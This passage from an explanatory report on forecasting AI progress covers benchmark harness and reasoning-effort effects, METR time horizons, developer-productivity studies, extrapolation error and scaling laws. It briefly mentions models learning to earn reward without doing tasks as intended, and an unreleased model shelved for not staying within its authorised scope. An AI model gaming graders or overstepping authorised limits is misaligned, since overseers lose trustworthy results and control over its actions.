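Predicting which model will lead next year is therefore close to guessing. The top score is easier to predict, because the forecast can be right whichever of several closely matched models reaches it.

### Where the gains come from

OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks repeatedly and rewards it for completing them. Rewards are easiest to assign when software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which may help explain why scores in those fields have climbed so steeply. Developers don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of a given gain came from each kind of training.

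A known weakness of the method is that as models improve, they also get better at earning the reward without doing the task as intended (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). A model that has learnt to satisfy graders could gain more on benchmarks, which are also graded, than in ordinary use.

More computation per answer can raise a score without any new training. Users of most leading models can choose how long the model reasons before it acts. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at the maximum. But it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its low-effort result. The maximum-effort run was cheaper than the run without reasoning, at about $26,000 compared with about $50,000, probably because a model that reasons less wastes more moves.

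The effort setting can also determine which model ranks first. thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that, at its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.2 led the composite index of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis in late November, but one setting lower it tied with its rivals.

The harness can have an even larger effect. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, ARC Prize published two best scores for it, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) with the adapter.

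With the adapter and no reasoning, Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Retaining its reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled its score without any change to the model itself, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

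Comparing scores across the two harnesses overstates the gain. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92 points, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the same harness, the gain was 55 points.

ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both scores because they have different uses. The Standard score is better for measuring a trend, since every developer's model gets the same minimal software. The adapter score is closer to what a competent user can get out of Astra. A forecaster who extrapolates only Standard scores would underestimate what such users can do, and could be surprised by a jump caused by changing two settings rather than by a new model.

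### What exists and what people can use

The public usually can't use the best model that exists. Before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, OpenAI limited a preview to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could have the model's capabilities assessed. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access over the next few days.

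OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but never released it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A forecast that OpenAI would release a new top model in October would therefore have been wrong, even though the company had built one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after the model it replaced.

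Two groups of users sometimes get different abilities from the same model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that limit dangerous cyber and biological work, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI added filters for some cybersecurity requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and is expanding Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted specialists fewer restrictions, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). A test of the public version will therefore understate what the model can do without its safeguards.

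The gap between internal and public models may be growing. According to Business Today, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. One is said to have helped an Anthropic mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary, some staff want to keep future models for internal use, and others want training to stop.

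This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with strong views, and other mathematicians need to check a claimed proof. The companies' own statements are more reliable. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow or hold back releases even when that is costly, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its own. If they do, release dates will depend more on policy and less on how fast the technology advances. Anyone writing a forecast question about "the best model" should specify whether unreleased models count.

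### Do users gain as fast as scores?

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks done with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the returning programmers' times by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the newcomers' times by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the results "only very weak evidence" of the size of any improvement. Taken at face value, the estimates would mean that the returning group went from a clear slowdown to a sizeable speedup within a year, while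 METR's time horizon for leading models grew about fivefold.

The trial required programmers to do some tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay away, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. The recorded times were also unreliable, because some programmers worked on other things while an AI agent was running.

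He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, avoided the recruitment problem by using one company's records. In June 2025 the company's technology chief gave staff twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged, with the help of AI. A pull request is a package of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

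The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09, but this increase also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with accumulated use.

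The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, estimate average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also consider the company, which set no spending limits on AI tools, closer to a best case than an average one.

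The study bears directly on month-scale forecasts because three notable Anthropic models came out during it. The researchers looked for a jump in output after each release, then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Better models may well have helped, but any such effect can't be separated from developers' growing experience in the data, and nobody could identify the release dates from the company's output.

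Each reviewer's load also doubled, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share that the company later had to reverse did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, though counting reversals would miss slower problems such as code that is hard to maintain.

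In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains further towards finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar user from the same week a year earlier. The tools spanned three generations: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

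| Output per developer | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights assumed for illustration, shows how strong the constraint is:

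finished output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code, human effort and finished output all start at 1, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Large further gains would require more human effort, or AI that can take over the later stages as well. If AI does take over those stages, releases could start growing quickly, and a forecast based on their earlier slow growth would be too low.

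The number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

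The choice of measure matters when AI companies describe their own progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's total output, if every line is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The GitHub findings are a reason for caution, because AI's effect looks largest when measured in lines of code.

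Users don't always prefer the model with the higher score. thezvi gathered feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra from an informal sample of enthusiasts, and most of it was negative. People said the model solves extremely hard problems but misunderstands what they want. In December he wrote that he was still mainly using Claude Opus 5.5 (thezvi, in *AI #197*).

OpenAI has broader data on its business customers. Weekly requests per active user to its most capable models rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* also compares 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing. Use of these models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on a benchmark of their work, but the correlation was only 0.34. Benchmark gains would then account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth, and with only 19 departments, even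 that could be due to chance.

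## How far can a capability trend be extended?

Extending a capability trend by three months usually gives a usable forecast. Over a year, small differences in the assumed growth rate compound, and the actual growth rate may change. On the evidence so far, a one-year forecast of METR's time horizon could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

### One starting point and three growth rates

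Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and in January 2026 METR estimated its 50% horizon at 320 minutes (5.3 hours). To project the leading horizon a year later, a forecaster has to choose a doubling time. The table uses three: 207 days, which is close to the seven months METR first reported, and METR's January fits to models from 2023 onwards (131 days) and from 2024 onwards (89 days).

| Time after November 2025 | 207-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 89-day doubling | Fastest divided by slowest |
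|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.2 hours | 8.6 hours | 10.9 hours | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 9.8 hours | 14 hours | 22 hours | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 18 hours | 37 hours | 92 hours | 5.1 |

(METR's January fit to all models since 2019, 196 days, would give 19 hours after a year instead of 18.)

The last column follows from the doubling times alone, with t in days:

fastest / slowest = 2^(t/89 − t/207)

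Every further three months multiplies the gap by another 1.5, so after two years it would be a factor of 26.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3, and that factor stays the same however long the forecast period is. With a doubling time of 131 days, the interval becomes 20 to 84 hours after a year. The starting point therefore matters much more than the choice of growth rate in a three-month forecast, and the growth rate matters more only after about eleven months.

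The 131-day rate has its own interval, 107 to 161 days. If its error were independent of the error in the starting point, the middle projection would have a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 93 hours, almost the same as the range between the slowest and fastest projections. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation assumes growth continues at a steady rate. The starting point may also be biased, since a model that has just set a record is more likely to have been measured too high than too low. Starting from the fitted line instead of the latest model would reduce this bias.

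It is also unclear how much improvement a doubling of the time horizon represents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method did, by all 12 of their measures.

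METR's expanded suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so the 37-hour and 92-hour projections extend the relationship between task length and difficulty as well as the trend. That relationship could be uneven for longer tasks. The horizon would jump with little real improvement where difficulty rises slowly with length, and would stall while models kept improving where difficulty rises steeply.

### What METR measured next

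Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, less than three months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three of the three-month projections.

This is weak evidence that growth had sped up. The confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 includes all three projections. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves changes the model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5, as large as the gap between the fastest and slowest projections at three months. Without the public tasks, the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly the slowest projection.

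METR's March 2026 correction, however, could put Opus 4.6 even further above the trend, because the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction and the earlier 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 does not. If the correction reduced Opus 4.5's horizon by the maximum of 20%, the starting point would be 256 minutes and the fastest three-month projection would be only 8.7 hours.

METR could not have settled the one-year projections with the same test, because it considers measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, and even the slowest projection passes 16 hours before the year is over. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in their November 2026 update. By Faisal's account of the update, the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is close to the middle projection of 37 hours.

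The match is loose because the tasks had changed and "about a week" was not a measured value. Still, a forecaster who had chosen the 131-day rate would have looked too cautious in February and about right in November. A single new model is not a good reason to abandon a trend based on many models.

### Scores with a ceiling

Benchmark scores can't keep doubling, so forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve:

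score = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is time, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the midpoint, when the score reaches half its ceiling.

If the ceiling is 100%, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow by a constant factor in each period. The best score on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest tasks, rose from 35% to 82% over roughly the course of 2025, so the odds rose from 0.54 to 4.6. Another year at the same rate would raise them to about 39, or a score of 97%. The score would rise by only 15 points, compared with 47 the year before, even though the odds grew at the same rate.

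The curve is hardest to fit before scores start to climb, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Far below the midpoint, the formula behaves like exponential growth, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces nearly the same scores as a low ceiling with an earlier midpoint. The table shows two invented curves with k = 0.25 per month.

| Month | Ceiling 100%, midpoint at month 24 | Ceiling 50%, midpoint at month 21 |
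|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 24 | 50% | 34% |
| 36 | 95% | 49% |

After a year of data, the curves differ by at most 0.1 points, far less than the noise in most benchmarks, but a year later they differ by 16 points. For most benchmarks, a forecaster can assume a ceiling near 100%, minus an allowance for faulty items, but can only guess the midpoint while every score is close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their estimates overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

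The time horizon has no known ceiling, so fitting an S-curve to it requires estimating one from the data. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. It fitted much more closely than METR's exponential did, and it put the inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. They present this result to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

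The curve does imply a ceiling, though, which can be checked against later models. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. The leading models on either side of that date were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite, and GPT-5, with 138, so the ceiling should be between three and five hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than three months after the last model in the paper's data. Even on the expanded suite, where o3 and GPT-5 have longer horizons, the implied ceiling would be at most about seven hours. The lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is below seven hours, but a horizon of about a working week does not fit the curve.

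The close fit was misleading for two reasons. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison less than rigorous. They also measured errors in minutes, so the few newest models, which have the longest horizons, largely determined the curve's shape. METR instead fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early and late models similar influence.

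### How extrapolation has performed

A backtest checks a forecasting method on past data, using only what was known at the time. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

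Some of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute (the amount of computation used to train it). Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score with an S-curve. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the first principal component, a single number that captures most of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for leading models.

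| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When forecasting from release date, it helps to predict a general capability measure first and then use it to predict benchmark scores, probably because the general measure rises in a fairly straight line while individual benchmarks flatten out. Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods, and it is also practical to use because developers publish it.

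Some of the test periods were only two months long, so Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. Their predictions for January 2026, published in February 2025, are a better test. The researchers used the Elo method to make separate predictions for a simple harness and for the best available set-up.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best set-up | Best result |
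|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 55% | 66% | 82% |

The SWE-bench Verified result is the score Anthropic reported when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for this benchmark was 6 points too high, and faulty test items may account for some of that. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, only slightly better than the median human forecast of 62%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate scores because it ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

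They also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 matches a human expert. METR's time-horizon suite includes five of these problems but grades each attempt only as pass or fail, so its results can't be used to check the forecast.

Elicitation made a larger difference than any of these errors. The two SWE-bench forecasts are 33 points apart for the same date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple harness Pimpale and colleagues used and 62.2% with the best public harness.

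METR reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its March 2025 paper. The paper's headline doubling time of seven months implied growth by a factor of only 2.4. The paper had also raised the possibility that horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024, which implied a factor of 4.8. This second fit covered a shorter period and was noisier, but it came much closer because growth had sped up. It would have done worse than the longer fit if the apparent acceleration had been noise.

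When Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their ability scale from September 2024, they also slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as close to a worst case because OpenAI was about to release the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later set a record on their scale was a reasoning model.

Naam points to a failure in the opposite direction. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied. METR's trend may still have been accurate for its benchmark, but a forecaster who applied it to a different kind of work would have been far too optimistic.

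### How long a break takes to show

Ho and colleagues dated the acceleration of 2024 by fitting two straight lines to the ability of leading models and choosing the meeting point that best fit the data, which was April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

Extending the old rate for a year after the break would have produced a forecast 0.34 units too low. Using the same researchers' conversion to time horizons, the predicted horizon would have been less than a third as long as the true one.

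They also tested how quickly their method detects such a change by simulating benchmark results in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. With moderate noise, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

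The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Suppose a real acceleration begins in one period out of ten and the method always detects it. In 100 periods it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one in four alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

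Real breaks have taken longer to recognise than simulated ones. The 2024 acceleration falls just short of the method's twofold threshold for flagging a break, so the method would have missed it even with hindsight. METR's paper first suggested a faster trend in March 2025, about eleven months after the date Ho and colleagues give for the acceleration.

The next possible break has followed the same pattern. METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, dates an acceleration to October 2025, 13 months earlier. It estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times, which is higher than earlier estimates because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi notes that the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a figure of 1.5 times or more, and that a later one, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7.

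The trend behind a one-year forecast may therefore have already changed. A change would appear first in the most recent data, but those data are also the noisiest.

### What could slow progress

The most specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. It began as a small share of the computing used for training, so developers could expand it quickly without adding much to the total. Making reinforcement learning ten times larger raises total training computing by 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. On this view, the fast growth since 2024 was a one-off, and the horizon should return to doubling about every seven months.

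Ge and colleagues model ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The product can keep growing roughly exponentially as long as one of them is still in its steep phase. Their fitted curves have inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. After that, growth would need a new breakthrough, though they accept that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade.

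METR's November 2026 update gives little support for a slowdown so far, since its doubling time is about 3.6 months, well below seven. But a slowdown that began in the summer would barely show yet in a trend fitted to several years of models, so the reinforcement-learning argument could still prove right in 2027.

Inference cost, the cost of running a model, is another possible limit. Part of the recent gain comes from letting models compute for longer on each task, and developers can't multiply that expense every year. ARC Prize's maximum-effort run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 for a set of small games. But costs have been falling quickly. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. High costs would probably limit what ordinary users can do before they limited record scores.

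Shortages of chips or electricity could stop developers from increasing training compute. Ho and colleagues separated gains due to more compute from gains due to better methods, which allows a rough estimate of how much such a stop would slow progress. They found that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of ability a year, compared with 0.55 in total. On their conversion, the horizon would then double about every seven and a half months. In the example that began with Opus 4.5, the horizon after a year would be 16 hours.

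Even a complete freeze in training compute would therefore leave growth only slightly below the slowest of the three projections. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, because it is based on three families of models from one developer. It may also be too high, since researchers need compute to discover better methods. Such a freeze is unlikely within a year because developers order chips and build data centres well in advance. Sarma and colleagues count trends in compute among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value.

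Progress could also remain fast on tasks that software can check while slowing elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

### What could speed it up

AI systems now help develop their successors. If this speeds up research, each new model arrives sooner and helps more with the next one.

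The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress on Anthropic's own combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain. Most of the help came from AI assisting researchers, with little from AI working alone.

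METR gave much less weight to informal polls on the company's chat system, in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking either point properly.

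Public models don't show a doubling of the pace either. If the 131-day doubling time had halved in November 2025, the leading horizon would have reached about 250 hours a year later, rather than one working week. Unreleased models may be well ahead of the public ones, but the comparison suggests that the acceleration is either smaller than METR estimates or mostly limited to the kind of test in the index.

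METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, less than a year away. This extrapolation extends the acceleration as well as the trend, and METR's interval for the acceleration is about 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to support a date.

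A gradual speed-up would make little difference to a one-year forecast. Suppose the horizon starts at 5.3 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year the horizon would be 46 hours, compared with 37 if the doubling time stayed constant, and that difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about the starting point. After two years, however, it would be about 1,130 hours instead of 250.

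## Can developers predict what a model will do before they train it?

Developers can use small training runs to predict a much larger model's average error on text, often very accurately. Predicting which tasks the model will be able to do is much harder. Such forecasts are based on a planned training run instead of the rate of past progress, so in principle they could help developers anticipate a jump that past trends don't show.

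### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in a text. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 3%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is

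L(C) = a × C^b + c

C is the training compute, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. A developer trains several small models in the same way, finds the a, b and c that best fit their losses, and then puts in the compute planned for the large model to predict its loss.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and the best fit is a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1.5. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the part of the loss above the floor by 21%. The table extends this hypothetical law, and one fitted to the same runs without a floor, to a run 10,000 times larger than the largest of the three.

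| Compute | Loss, law with a floor | Loss, law without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 3.10 |
| 100 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.72 |

The two laws agree to within half a percent on the small runs but differ by 14% on the large one. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for exploring real training runs, warns of the same problem: without a floor, the formula predicts too low a loss at very large compute. Standard confidence intervals don't account for this error because they assume the formula is correct. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found in a simulation that such intervals are too narrow beyond the range of the data.

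Even so, real forecasts of loss have done well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code with high accuracy, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It did so shortly after training began, without using any partial results. More recently, Marin, an open project that trains language models, published a loss forecast before training the largest model in its Delphi series. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

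### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4's abilities

OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

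The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because developers can't extrapolate from a success rate of zero. It therefore can't predict abilities that small models lack completely, which are the ones a safety team would most want to know about in advance.

OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

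### Why success on a task can rise so suddenly

Most benchmarks give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and the model has the same chance of getting each step right. Its chance of completing the task is then the per-step chance raised to the tenth power.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Gain over the previous row |
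|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.2 points |
| 80% | 10.7% | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 24.1 points |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task by 56 percentage points. A model with 60% success per step would score zero on a benchmark of 100 such tasks more often than not. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which makes the rise less steep.

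In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage created by the choice of score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores which count only exact answers can jump while the model's probability for each correct token improves smoothly. The ten-step task is an example of this.

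Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the mirage argument on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored partly trained models by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct answer, and by the Brier score. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after loss fell below a threshold. Since the last two measures give partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the threshold.

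The dispute matters to forecasters because it is about whether they can use small models to predict when a larger one will succeed at a task. If success per step improves steadily, a developer can measure it and calculate when the whole task will become feasible, but if the probability of the right answer also stays flat until a threshold, the developer has nothing to measure beforehand. In either case, the change is sudden for anyone who needs the whole task done.

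### How probability shifts among wrong answers

Even if the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises smoothly, that probability alone doesn't determine whether the model will choose it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-way question on which the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three answers get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probability the model will assign to each wrong answer.

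The researchers measured how much this matters using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation with training compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the researchers calculated that probability relative to the other available answers, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

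These shifts don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the result only if one of them is close in probability to the correct answer. Switching to the Brier score did not solve the problem either. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question separately, but for a given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

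Loss is also an imperfect predictor of ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on tasks, and that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that loss predicts ability more reliably when the mix of training data stays fixed, because models with the same loss then have similar abilities even if their designs differ. A developer who changes the data may have to measure the relationship between loss and ability again.

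### Getting a signal from small models

Marin forecasts accuracy in two steps. It first uses training compute to predict a measure that changes gradually, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and then converts that measure to accuracy with an S-curve fitted to other models. In the Delphi series, accuracy stays close to chance below about 10²¹ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) of training compute, while the probabilities improve smoothly.

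Another approach makes the test easier until small models can pass some of it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models hints, such as a worked solution with some of its words hidden. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models without hints scored close to zero until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The researchers fitted one curve relating score to compute and hint level, then used it to predict a larger model's score without hints.

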